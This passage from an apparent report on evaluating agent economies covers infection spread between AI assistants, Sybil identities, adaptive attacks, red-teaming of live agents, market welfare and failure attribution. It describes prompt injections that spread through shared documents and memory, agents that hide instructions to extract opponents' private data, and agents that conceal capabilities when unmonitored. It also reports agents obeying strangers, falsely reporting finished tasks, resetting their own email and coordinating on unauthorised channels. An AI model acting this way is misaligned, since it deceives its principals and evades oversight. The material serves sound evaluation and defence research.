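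Few studies measure *R*. *Share-Borne AI Virus* comes closest. Each of its 12 larger simulations had 30 assistants, three of which started with an infected document. Assistants infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and *R* later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. The *share affected*, the number of agents compromised at any point divided by all agents present, was 60–80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

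Transmission was much more uneven than the averages suggest. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The assistants that spread the most infections were those whose documents had the most readers. The assumption about isolation also failed, because documents remained in use. In one simulation, a single document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections. Resetting the assistant that wrote it would not have stopped this, so the hours active in the formula have to cover how long the document stays in use as well as how long the agent is active.

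In these simulations, every assistant used the same model and the software did not screen what went into memory. The results show that *R* can exceed 1 under those conditions, but they do not establish that this is typical of agents in use.

*AgentWorm* projects reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying attack success rates of 40% to 84% by an assumed five contacts per interaction cycle. These numbers are not directly comparable with *R* above, because they count new cases per cycle, whereas *R* counts them until isolation. The projection removes only 5% of infections per cycle, so the researchers' own figure for the whole infectious period is much higher, at 21 to 32. Two studies can therefore both report "2" for quantities that differ by a factor of ten. Wu and colleagues warn more generally that a single-step test cannot determine *R*, because it also depends on how often agents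 meet and how quickly someone intervenes.

It is hard to measure how often agents meet. Wu and colleagues inspected 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found several possible paths between runs that were supposed to be separate. In one set-up, they passed data between two supposedly isolated environments through a network that both had joined by default. The same attempt failed in another set-up, which used separate networks. An evaluator who counts only the intended channels may therefore report a contact rate of zero when agents are in contact. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated through unauthorised message boards.

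*Time to containment* needs a defined start and end. It could run to the last transmission from either the first compromise or the moment an operator notices. The second version leaves out the delay before detection, so it will look better wherever detection is slow. Results must also include outbreaks that are still uncontained when a test ends. In 65 of the 69 DeepSeek runs in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the infection had either reached everyone or was probably still spreading when the simulation ended. The paper treated these chains as cut off, corrected for this with a standard method for incomplete observations, and estimated that 85% of chains would survive to a seventh transmission. Without the correction, a short test would have made the attack look self-limiting.

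### The price of a crowd

An attacker who cannot compromise other agents may be able to create new ones. *Sybil identities* are many apparently separate identities controlled by one party, and they matter in any system that counts participants, such as one that relies on ratings or votes. Reid and colleagues describe an operator whose identities vouch for one another until a newcomer sees what looks like a popular, well-reviewed seller.

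A count of fake identities is a poor security metric, partly because the defender rarely knows it. A better one is the *cost of gaining influence*: the least an attacker must spend to move a decision by a stated amount. Suppose a camera shop has 200 genuine ratings that average 3.0 out of 5, and its operator wants 4.0. He needs *n* five-star ratings such that

$$\frac{200 \times 3 + 5n}{200 + n} = 4$$

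which gives *n* = 200. If a new identity costs €0.10, the extra point costs €20, and one fraudulent sale of a €300 camera pays for it many times over. At €5 per identity, the point costs €1,000. If the registry counts only one rating per verified principal, the operator's 200 identities together move the average to just 3.01, and he has to find 200 people willing to lend their names.

An evaluator has to estimate the money and time an attacker would need by the easiest route, which may not be registering new identities. Identities with a long clean history take time to build, but an attacker might instead compromise agents that already have a good reputation. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Cui and Du in which a minority of controlled agents pulled a debate towards the attacker's conclusion. When influence is this likely to spread between agents, it is easy to gain even if new identities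 are expensive.

Tying each agent to a verified principal would most directly make Sybil identities harder to create, but checks such as state documents or phone numbers are hard to extend to a whole open ecosystem. Without such checks, Sybil identities also distort the other population metrics. If 300 of 1,000 agents are compromised, an attacker can lower the affected share from 30% to 3% by registering 9,000 idle identities, without making anyone safer. Counting principals instead of agents avoids this, but only where someone can establish who the principals are. The Moltbook figures come to about 88 agents per known principal, which suggests that identities there were easy to create. This ratio doesn't measure how many were Sybil identities, since one person can have honest reasons to run several agents.

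### What zero failures show

Suppose the shopping agent withstands all 300 attacks in a test. If the true success rate of such attacks is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the test is compatible with a success rate of almost 1%. When a test records no failures, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Wu and colleagues used 20 scenarios, so a result of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 14%, and they note that so small a baseline cannot resolve rare failures. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

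Rare failures matter more in a large population. If an agent fails on its own once in 10,000 decisions, and the population makes 10,000 independent decisions in an afternoon, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Where *R* is above 1, a single failure may be enough to spread through the population.

The bound also assumes that tested and future attacks are independent random draws from the same pool. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are not 300 independent trials. Attackers also choose their attacks rather than drawing them at random. Suppose that only one of 1,000 possible attacks works, but it works every time. An evaluator who tries 300 of them at random has a 70% chance of missing it, and would then correctly report that a randomly chosen attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. An attacker who finds the working attack can keep using it and succeed every time.

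Security is harder to measure when an evaluator tests a counterparty that may have a reason to hide what it can do. Reid and colleagues call this the concealed-capability evaluation limit. An agent might behave well in a test environment and differently once real money is involved. More trials don't help, because they only narrow the bound on the agent's behavior under test, and the buyer needs to know how it will behave in a real transaction.

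A good record in real trading has the same weakness. Reid and colleagues describe "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Three hundred honest sales at €10 are weak evidence that an agent will be honest in a sale at €10,000. Agents are also not good at spotting a hostile partner from its behaviour. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, which Reid and colleagues cite, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

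Evaluators can look for concealment directly by changing only what an agent is told about its situation, for example that it is being evaluated or that nobody is monitoring it. Reid and colleagues call this a honeypot evaluation. If the agent's conduct changes, that is an important finding. If it doesn't, the agent may be consistent, or it may not have believed what it was told. Either way, the buyer's evaluator still has to decide how capable an adversary her own agent should face in a test.

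### Attackers who keep trying

Most benchmarks measure security with a fixed set of attacks. Such a set measures resistance to past attacks, and developers can tune their agents to it. An adaptive attacker studies each failure, changes the attack and tries again.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* shows how much a persistent search for attacks can matter when measuring security. An AI agent, with some human guidance, revised the attack after examining where it had failed. The researchers then froze the attack and tested it in new settings. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it took 4,002 development jobs to find an attack that met the researchers' standard. In the final test, that attack compromised at least one assistant in 80% of runs and spread to another in 57%.

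The same researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of development runs. Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage, and an evaluator who stopped testing it then would have rated it far too highly. The researchers therefore do not conclude that Grok is immune. They expect attacks on stronger models to be more expensive to find, but still possible. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only one completed search on a resistant model.

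An attack success rate is incomplete without a measure of the attacker's effort. It would be more informative to report the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, or the effort needed for the first success. Ranking models also requires equal effort against each one. In the main test, the attack gave its goal to 38% of Luna assistants and 98% of DeepSeek assistants, but the researchers put very different amounts of effort into different models, so the gap at equal effort is unknown.

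Even modest persistence helps an attacker. In the *AgentWorm* trials, automatic retries raised the attack success rate considerably for several models. The most specific written warning in the agents' instructions reduced attack success only from 65% to 37%.

Defences also need testing against attacks that adapt to them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an ordinary classifier flagged every infected memory from the paper's main attack, with 4 false alarms among 24 harmless memories. This is encouraging, but the attack came from an adaptive search against software with no such classifier. The result therefore shows how the defence performs on a fixed set of examples, not against an attack adapted to evade it. Deng and colleagues list evaluation against adaptive adversaries, at the scale of a web of agents, among the field's open problems.

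### Twenty researchers and six live agents

People are adaptive attackers too, and they think of attacks that no benchmark includes. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had twenty AI researchers test six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, with persistent memory, email accounts, file access and the ability to run commands, and they talked to people and to one another on Discord. Each agent had an owner, but the other researchers could also contact it and were invited to try to break it.

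Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches. The eleven cases they describe include agents that obeyed people other than their owner, disclosed private information, carried out destructive commands, used up resources in endless loops, accepted a false identity or passed unsafe practices to other agents. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

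In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. The researcher kept pressing, and the agent, after asking twice for confirmation, reset its own email set-up. It lost access to its mail and did not reliably check that the secret was gone. A benchmark of hostile instructions could easily miss this failure, because each request sounds fairly harmless and the damage came from the agent's decision to reset its email.

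Shapira and colleagues also describe five failed attempts, including efforts to manipulate agents socially and to make them tamper with data. The 11 successes among their 16 cases don't give a success rate, because the researchers chose what to try, changed their approach as they went, and wrote up representative cases without counting every attempt. They state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. Their several counterexamples do show that weaknesses exist, since one is enough to show that.

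The set-up was also unusually exposed. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. They gave the agents unrestricted command access, in some cases with administrator rights. A careful operator would have prevented some of these failures. But in an open ecosystem nobody can require other operators to be careful, so a well-secured agent may still have to deal with poorly secured ones.

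An evaluator could turn such a finding into a metric by choosing one kind of failure, such as obeying a stranger, sending each agent several hundred varied requests from people who are not its owner, and counting how many it carries out. The resulting rate would cover only the requests the evaluator thought of.

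## How can one measure whether an agent economy works and pays?

An agent can resist every attack in a security test and still buy the wrong camera or cost more to run than it saves. An evaluation of an agent economy therefore has to check whether the agents' principals get goods they want at prices close to the best available, and whether taking part covers its costs, including computation, checking, fees and mistakes. Either can be true without the other. For example, shopping agents might find every buyer the cheapest suitable camera even though each search costs more than it saves, and an agent that costs almost nothing to run can be worth using even if it often picks the second-best camera.

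### Four measures of a market

*Achieved welfare* is the surplus traders obtained, divided by the largest surplus any set of trades could have given them. In the constructed market where half the buyers valued the product at 15, a price of 18 produced a surplus of 500 out of a possible 750, so achieved welfare was 67%.

This percentage is hard to interpret without a lower reference point. Suppose shopping agents reach 85% of the best possible welfare, but buyers who picked at random among suitable sellers would reach 80%. The agents have closed only a quarter of the gap between random and perfect choice. To calculate either figure, the evaluator has to know what each item is worth to each trader. She can set these values in a simulation, but in a real market she has to ask people or infer the values from their choices. People have reason to misreport them, since a buyer who would pay €300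 may say €250 to get a lower price.

The *division of surplus* is the share that each group receives, where a group might be the sellers or the principals whose agents run on a cheap model. This division can change a great deal while achieved welfare stays the same, as it did in the first version of the constructed market. The evaluator should also check how an agent obtained its share. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles* reports on a competition at MIT in which agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, which Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed. One of the most effective agents, which would rate as excellent on surplus alone, hid instructions in its messages that made its opponents reveal private information.

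*Market concentration* describes how much of a market's sales go to a few sellers. A common index adds up the squares of the sellers' market shares. The index is 3 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.33 for three sellers with equal shares and 1 for a single seller. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same concentration. Before calculating the index, the evaluator has to combine the sales of all agents that act for the same principal, because a shop that sells through 20 agents would otherwise look like 20 small competitors.

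*Preference fit* is how closely an agent's choices match those its principal would make. One way to measure it is to have both rank the same items and count the pairs they put in the same order. An agent that guesses will get about 50% of the pairs right.

### A simulated market with 400 agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market simulation, built mostly at Microsoft, in which agents represent both customers and businesses. The larger version has 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customers, menus and prices are synthetic, and the businesses are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extra features, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions businesses and pays for an offer.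 Business agents can answer questions and make offers, but they cannot contact a customer first.

The study calculates what a purchase is worth to a customer as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where *V* is the value of having the need met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order includes every item and feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $12 on average, *V* is $24, and an order for $11 from a suitable restaurant gives the customer $13. The same order from a restaurant without live music gives −$11, as if the customer had thrown the food away. Welfare is the sum of *U* over all completed purchases.

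This sum is the buyers' surplus, not the total surplus, so it falls when restaurants charge more for the same meals. The all-or-nothing rule also penalizes a missing patio as much as a missing dinner. This measure suits a study of how well customers' agents choose, but it leaves out how well the businesses do.

To find out where welfare is lost, Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules that used different amounts of information. They also gave the agents two kinds of search. One returned the three businesses that best matched the request. The other was an ordinary text search that returned pages of ten results for queries the agents wrote themselves.

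With the text search, agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better for their customers than either picking at random among businesses with the right items or picking the cheapest of those businesses without checking the extra features. With the ideal search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. So these models could question three good candidates and choose among them, but customer welfare fell when they had to find the candidates themselves. Some smaller models had more basic problems. Qwen3-14B, for instance, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without any clear criterion.

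Longer lists of search results reduced welfare, even though they contained at least as many good restaurants. When the text search returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal setting. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases as a result. The researchers suspect that unsuitable businesses fill up the agent's context and send many of the early offers, which the agent tends to accept.

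Customers' agents took the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of the first offer at 10 to 30 times, but this ratio is unstable because the third offer's share is close to zero. If first offers win 90% of sales, the advantage is 30-fold when third offers win 3% but only 10-fold when they win 9%. The least biased result also lies outside the stated range. With contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a 4.5-fold advantage. The concentration index is more stable. If the second offer won the remaining 27%, sales were as concentrated as in a market with 2.2 equal sellers, compared with 1 for a model that always takes the first offer.

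Neither number measures how much customers lose by taking the first offer. If three offers are equally good, a customer who takes the first loses nothing and saves some computation. Customers lose when a better offer comes later, and an evaluator can measure this loss by delaying the best offer and recording how far welfare falls. Bansal and colleagues argue that the bias would push businesses to invest in fast replies instead of better goods. This is plausible, but they did not observe it because the businesses in their simulation cannot learn or adapt.

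The researchers also let a business lie in its description. It could invent awards, make up customer reviews, warn of food poisoning at its competitors, or insert a mild or an aggressive prompt injection. They measured the average number of payments, out of three, that the lying business received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, although the aggressive injection worked to some extent on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the lying business, and invented awards and reviews also worked on the last two. A diverted payment does not always harm the customer, since a restaurant with a fake award may still serve the right dish at a fair price. An evaluator therefore needs to measure customers' welfare as well as count payments.

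All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe the agents that people use in late 2026. The method will stay useful for longer, because anyone can run the simulation with newer models. Some evidence also suggests that more capable models will not automatically produce better markets. *Open Agent Bazaar*, the software company Swarms' documentation for its version of another market simulation, describes a paper that ranked models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by their market behaviour and found that the ranking did not follow general capability. This is a vendor's summary, so it carries less weight than the Microsoft results.

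### When some people have better agents

A simulation can't show whether people are happy with what their agents buy. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods that the company ran for a week among 69 of its employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each person's agent had a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

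Anthropic also ran three copies of the market with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. This random assignment let Anthropic estimate what the better model was worth. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

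| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so an Opus buyer saved roughly 12%. The price effects concern how surplus is divided, because whatever an Opus seller gains on an item, the buyer loses. The additional deals are harder to interpret. They may have created new surplus, or Opus agents may have taken deals that Haiku agents would have made. Comparing people within the same market cannot separate these explanations.

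Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this $5.55 difference overstates the effect of the buyer's model because the items were not the same. In the table's estimates, which compare prices for the same item, the buyer's model accounts for only $2.45. Even this may be too high, since Anthropic did not randomize which trades took place, and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

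The employees rated deals by Opus and Haiku agents as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. They also ranked the results of all four markets without knowing which models had been used. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's results for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Still, satisfaction ratings cannot replace price data, because people who got worse prices were about as satisfied as everyone else.

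The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard received about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining effect was not significant. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less.

This design gives good evidence that a difference between two models can move money from one person to another without either of them noticing. The size of the effect in other markets is much less certain, because the participants were colleagues who volunteered, nobody set out to cheat, and both models came from the same company. A consumer whose agent negotiates with a large retailer's agent might lose much more than $2.45, or might be protected by a fixed price.

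### How well an agent knows its principal

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but did not know he had the same board. The number of deals and their prices would not have revealed this mistake.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) directly measured how well agents' choices matched the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the agents'. On average, agents put 61% of book pairs in the same order as the employees they represented, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

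Anthropic considers 61% surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It is still a weak basis for trading. Suppose an agent makes 100 swaps, each for a book that it ranks higher than the one it gives up. If it is right about 61 of them, the other 39 leave its principal with a book he likes less, and the balance is only 22 improvements. (It may do better when one book suits the principal far more than the other, since such pairs are probably easier to judge.)

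According to Anthropic, the agents traded well by their own rankings, and the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented (their principals). An evaluator can separate the loss due to missing information from the loss due to poor trading by calculating the best possible allocation under the principals' rankings and again under the agents' rankings. If the first allocation would give the principals 100 points, the second would give them 70, and the actual trades gave them 65, then missing information accounts for 30 of the 35 lost points and trading for 5. In this example, a longer interview might recover many of the lost points, since a stronger negotiator could recover very few.

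Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. Clubic, which gives the number of participants as 201, reports that half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. Ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, and agents on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on Haiku. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives the scale as 0 to 1. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so they did follow their instructions, yet they scored only slightly lower.

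Re-running the same market with only one thing changed is a stronger design than comparing people within one market, because researchers can also change the model for everyone and see how the whole market responds. But these scores used Claude's rankings of the books instead of the employees' own, and the two often disagreed. The 0.12 therefore measures how much better Opus is at getting what the agent believes its principal wants, and the principal's real gain could be much smaller.

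According to Realtid, the report on the experiment suggests that agents may need something like the licensing exams that human brokers take, including a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A pairwise ranking would test this in a few minutes, and an agent could take it before spending any money.

### Does a task pay?

All the measures so far leave out what it costs to use an agent. To include this, an evaluator can work out the *net value per task*, which is what a principal gains on average by giving the agent one task:

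$$\text{net value} = pV - C - K - F - (1-p)L$$

Here *p* is the success rate, *V* the value of a success, *C* the cost of computation, *K* the cost of checking the result, *F* the fees, and *L* the loss when the agent fails. Suppose a success is worth $10, computation costs $0.50, checking costs $1, fees are $0.30, and a failure costs the principal $20.

| Success rate | Value gained | Computation, checking and fees | Expected loss | Net value |
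|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $9.00 | $1.80 | $2.00 | $5.20 |
| 80% | $8.00 | $1.80 | $4.00 | $2.20 |
| 70% | $7.00 | $1.80 | $6.00 | −$0.80 |

An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might rank well on a benchmark, but its principal would be better off leaving these tasks undone. Setting net value to zero gives the success rate at which the agent breaks even:

$$p = \frac{L + C + K + F}{V + L} = \frac{21.80}{30} \approx 73\%$$

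Each percentage point of reliability is worth $0.30 here, more than the principal would save if computation cost half as much. The break-even success rate depends mainly on the size of the loss from a failure. If a failure cost only $2, the break-even rate would be 32%. An agent with the same success rate can therefore be worth using for one kind of task and lose money on another.

Checking adds a cost to each task but reduces the average loss from a failure. Suppose a failure costs $20 on average with checking and $40 without it. If checking costs $1 per task, it pays when the agent fails more than once in 20 tasks. A principal whose agent fails once in 50 tasks would save money by not checking. That choice is reasonable if she knows the average loss, but she may not know it.

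An average loss of $20 per failure can hide a rare disaster. For example, 999 of every 1,000 failures might cost nothing and the remaining one $20,000. With a success rate of 90%, the disaster would happen on average once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 300 tasks would have a 97% chance of missing it, and the evaluator would then estimate net value at $7.20 instead of $5.20.

Loss estimates also depend on who deals with the agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory. A trial with customers who only wanted to buy something would have given a much lower *L*. The evaluator should therefore estimate the loss under attack as well as under ordinary use, and state how often she expects attacks.

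An agent's success rate depends on the whole set-up, not only on the model. In Project Vend, a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and at first did it badly. Anthropic thinks the model was intelligent enough but probably lacked the right tools. In a second phase, the company improved the agent's web search and added more agents, including one acting as chief executive. Such changes can raise the success rate, but each added agent also uses computation. An evaluator who combines the improved version's success rate with the simple version's cost will overstate net value.

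An agent can have a positive net value and still not be worth using, because the buyer might get more value by doing the task herself. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on the economics of AI agents, say users trade off the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Suppose the buyer would succeed 98% of the time on her own, pay the same fee, need no separate check, and spend $5 worth of her time. Her net value would be $4.10, less than the $5.20 she would get from the agent with a 90% success rate, so she should use the agent. If her time is worth only $3, she gets $6.10 without the agent and should not use it, even though its benchmark score is the same.

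### What agents already pay for

Some real payment data are available for testing whether agent services make money. x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for an online service when requesting it, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar. The payments appear on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments over 30 days on Base, one of the networks that carry them. These payments totaled $639,049 and went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers.

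The average payment was therefore about 5.5 cents. Payments this small are possible only because x402 avoids the fixed fees of card payments. Jin and colleagues cite a standard online card rate of 2.9% plus $0.30, at which the fee would be more than five times the average payment. In the formula for net value, a lower *F* makes more very small tasks worth doing.

The results for sellers are less encouraging. Average revenue was $7.58 per seller over the 30 days, which would hardly pay for a server. This average can mislead, because a few sellers may earn most of the money while thousands are experiments that nobody expects to earn anything. To judge whether selling pays, an evaluator would need the distribution of revenue and the sellers' costs, but the ledger doesn't record costs.

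A payment on the ledger also doesn't prove that two parties traded, because one person can own both the sending and the receiving address. An operator could make a million payments of five cents back and forth between two of her own addresses, perhaps to make a new service look popular. This would create $50,000 of apparent trade, and she would lose only the network's charges. Jin and colleagues identified payments by matching the payer, the recipient and the amount, so they would have counted all of hers.

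Evaluators can look for such *self-dealing* by checking whether the same source funded the buyer's and the seller's addresses, and whether the money returns to where it started. They can also measure net flows, which are more robust than totals because the operator's million payments add up to a net transfer of zero. Verified principals on both sides would be the strongest evidence, but as with ratings from fake identities, open networks rarely provide it.

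Subsidies also distort measurements of an agent economy, even when the trade is genuine, because someone else bears part of the cost. For example, the agent with a 70% success rate loses $0.80 per task. If a platform contributes $1 per task to attract users, the principal gains $0.20 and has a good reason to continue, but the platform and the principal together still lose $0.80. An evaluator should therefore calculate net value with and without the subsidy, and see how much trade remains after it ends. Project Deal had a mild form of this problem, since Anthropic supplied every agent's budget. When asked, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service, but an intention to pay is weaker evidence than a payment.

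Counts of registered agents are even harder to interpret. ERC-8004, which Jin and colleagues call EIP-8004, is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. By August 2026, there were 386,665 such identities and 527,270 feedback records about them across 26 networks. Which network ranks first depends on whether one counts identities or feedback. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, or about one record for every 20 identities. Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the feedback, or about ten records per identity.

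Even feedback does not prove that an agent did useful work, because operators can rate their own agents. Jin and colleagues therefore looked at the activity of some registered agents. They sampled the roughly 5% of all identities that advertised a service through MCP and traced 605 blockchain accounts from that sample. Of these accounts, 445 had sent at least one successful transaction between January and the start of August. This suggests that most of the sampled accounts were in use, but not necessarily by agents. Where an agent had no account of its own, the researchers used its owner's, so a person may have made some of the transactions.

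### Effects on people outside the market

Net value per task counts only what the principal gains and loses, but agents' trades can also affect people who take no part in them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify agent economies by how they arise and by how *permeable* they are, meaning how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They expect that, without deliberate design, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge. They see opportunities for coordination in such an economy, but also risks of wider economic instability and growing inequality.

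In a permeable economy, the evaluator also has to count the effects on outsiders. x402 is permeable, because its sellers receive a currency that they can exchange for dollars. Magentic Marketplace is impermeable, because its agents' choices don't change what anyone outside the simulation pays. Suppose each task in the earlier example slows down a public service and costs its human users $0.40 in total. The principal still gains $5.20, but the users' loss reduces society's gain by $0.40. The $0.30 fee reduces the principal's gain by more than society's, because it is income for the payment service and only the resources that the service uses up are a cost to society.

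The $0.40 is much harder to estimate than to add to the sum. An evaluator would have to compare the prices, waiting times or incomes of people in similar markets, some with few agents and some with many. Ezaki and colleagues could do this for travel times in their traffic game because they controlled who took part. In an open ecosystem, markets with many agents will also differ from the others in many other ways.

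Inequality is easier to study. As one remedy, Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions in which every person's agent starts with the same budget, so that wealth does not decide who gets scarce resources. The agents in Project Deal also started with equal budgets, but those on Opus still paid less and sold for more. Haggling rewards negotiating skill more than a well-designed auction would, so an auction might not produce the same gap. Still, equal budgets alone do not show that such an auction is fair, so an evaluator would have to compare the results of people with strong and weak agents.

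## How can accountability and governance be measured?

The formula for net value counts every failure as a loss to the agent's own principal. But if the shopping agent pays €300 for a camera that never arrives, the buyer may think the shop, the registry or the agent's developer should bear the loss. *Accountability* means that someone can find out who caused a harm and make the responsible party answer for it. *Governance* also includes the rules on what agents may do and the means of enforcing them.

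Besides evaluation, Reid and colleagues name three governance practices that become harder when agents interact. Attribution traces an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Authorisation keeps each agent within the mandate its principal gave it. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and step in. Evaluators can quantify all three, but researchers have so far tested some much more than others.

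### A rule, compliance with it, and its effect

Suppose a marketplace requires every agent to have a verified principal. Anyone can read the terms to confirm that the rule exists. *Compliance* is the share of agents that meet it, say 900 out of 1,000. The *effect* is what the rule changes for people, such as how many defrauded buyers get their money back. Even with full compliance, the rule could have no effect if the verified principals are shell companies with no assets.

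The *share tied to a verified principal* also depends on whether it is measured by agents or by payments. If the 100 unverified agents receive 60% of all payments, then 90% of agents are tied to a verified principal, but those agents receive only 40% of the money. An evaluator should report both figures.

A registry entry may not be enough to identify a principal. Several principals may share one account, an agent may serve several people without recording who gave it which task, or the identity records may not name an owner. Reid and colleagues treat these as gaps that existing technology can close inside one organisation. A practical test is to sample completed transactions, try to name the principal behind each, and count how many names are right. In an open environment, the evaluator also has to state how much of the population the sample represents, because self-hosted agents often have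 no issuer to vouch for them.

Record-keeping has the same three levels. According to Reid and colleagues, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the full chain of actions. An auditor can check whether an organisation keeps such logs, but it is harder to know whether anyone can use them to find the cause of a failure.

### Finding the agent at fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can identify which agent caused a failure and when. It used 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that had tried to answer questions requiring, for example, web research. An algorithm had assembled most of the teams, but one, Magentic-One, was a mature system designed by hand.

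The researchers call an error *decisive* if correcting that one action, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \underset{(i,t):\ \Delta_{i,t}=1}{\arg\min}\ t$$

Here Δ is 1 if correcting agent *i*'s action at step *t* would have made the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one agent looks up a wrong price in step 4 and another makes an addition error in step 7. Correcting only the addition would still give a wrong total, so the decisive error is in step 4.

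Zhang and colleagues had models read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. For the hand-designed team, the best method found about 9% of the decisive steps.

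Models score higher at identifying the responsible agent than the responsible step partly because the task is easier. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can act many times in one run, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. If five agents take ten steps each, a random guess finds the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. Attribution scores should therefore be reported alongside the score for random guessing on the same logs.

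People also find it hard to identify the cause of a failure. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their judgements and disagreed about some of these before settling on an answer. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was the most serious. A tool that scored 100% would have matched the answers the experts agreed on, which is not quite the same as finding the true cause.

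A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by starting from runs that succeeded. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know the cause of all 12,326 failures. However, an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent would have made by itself.

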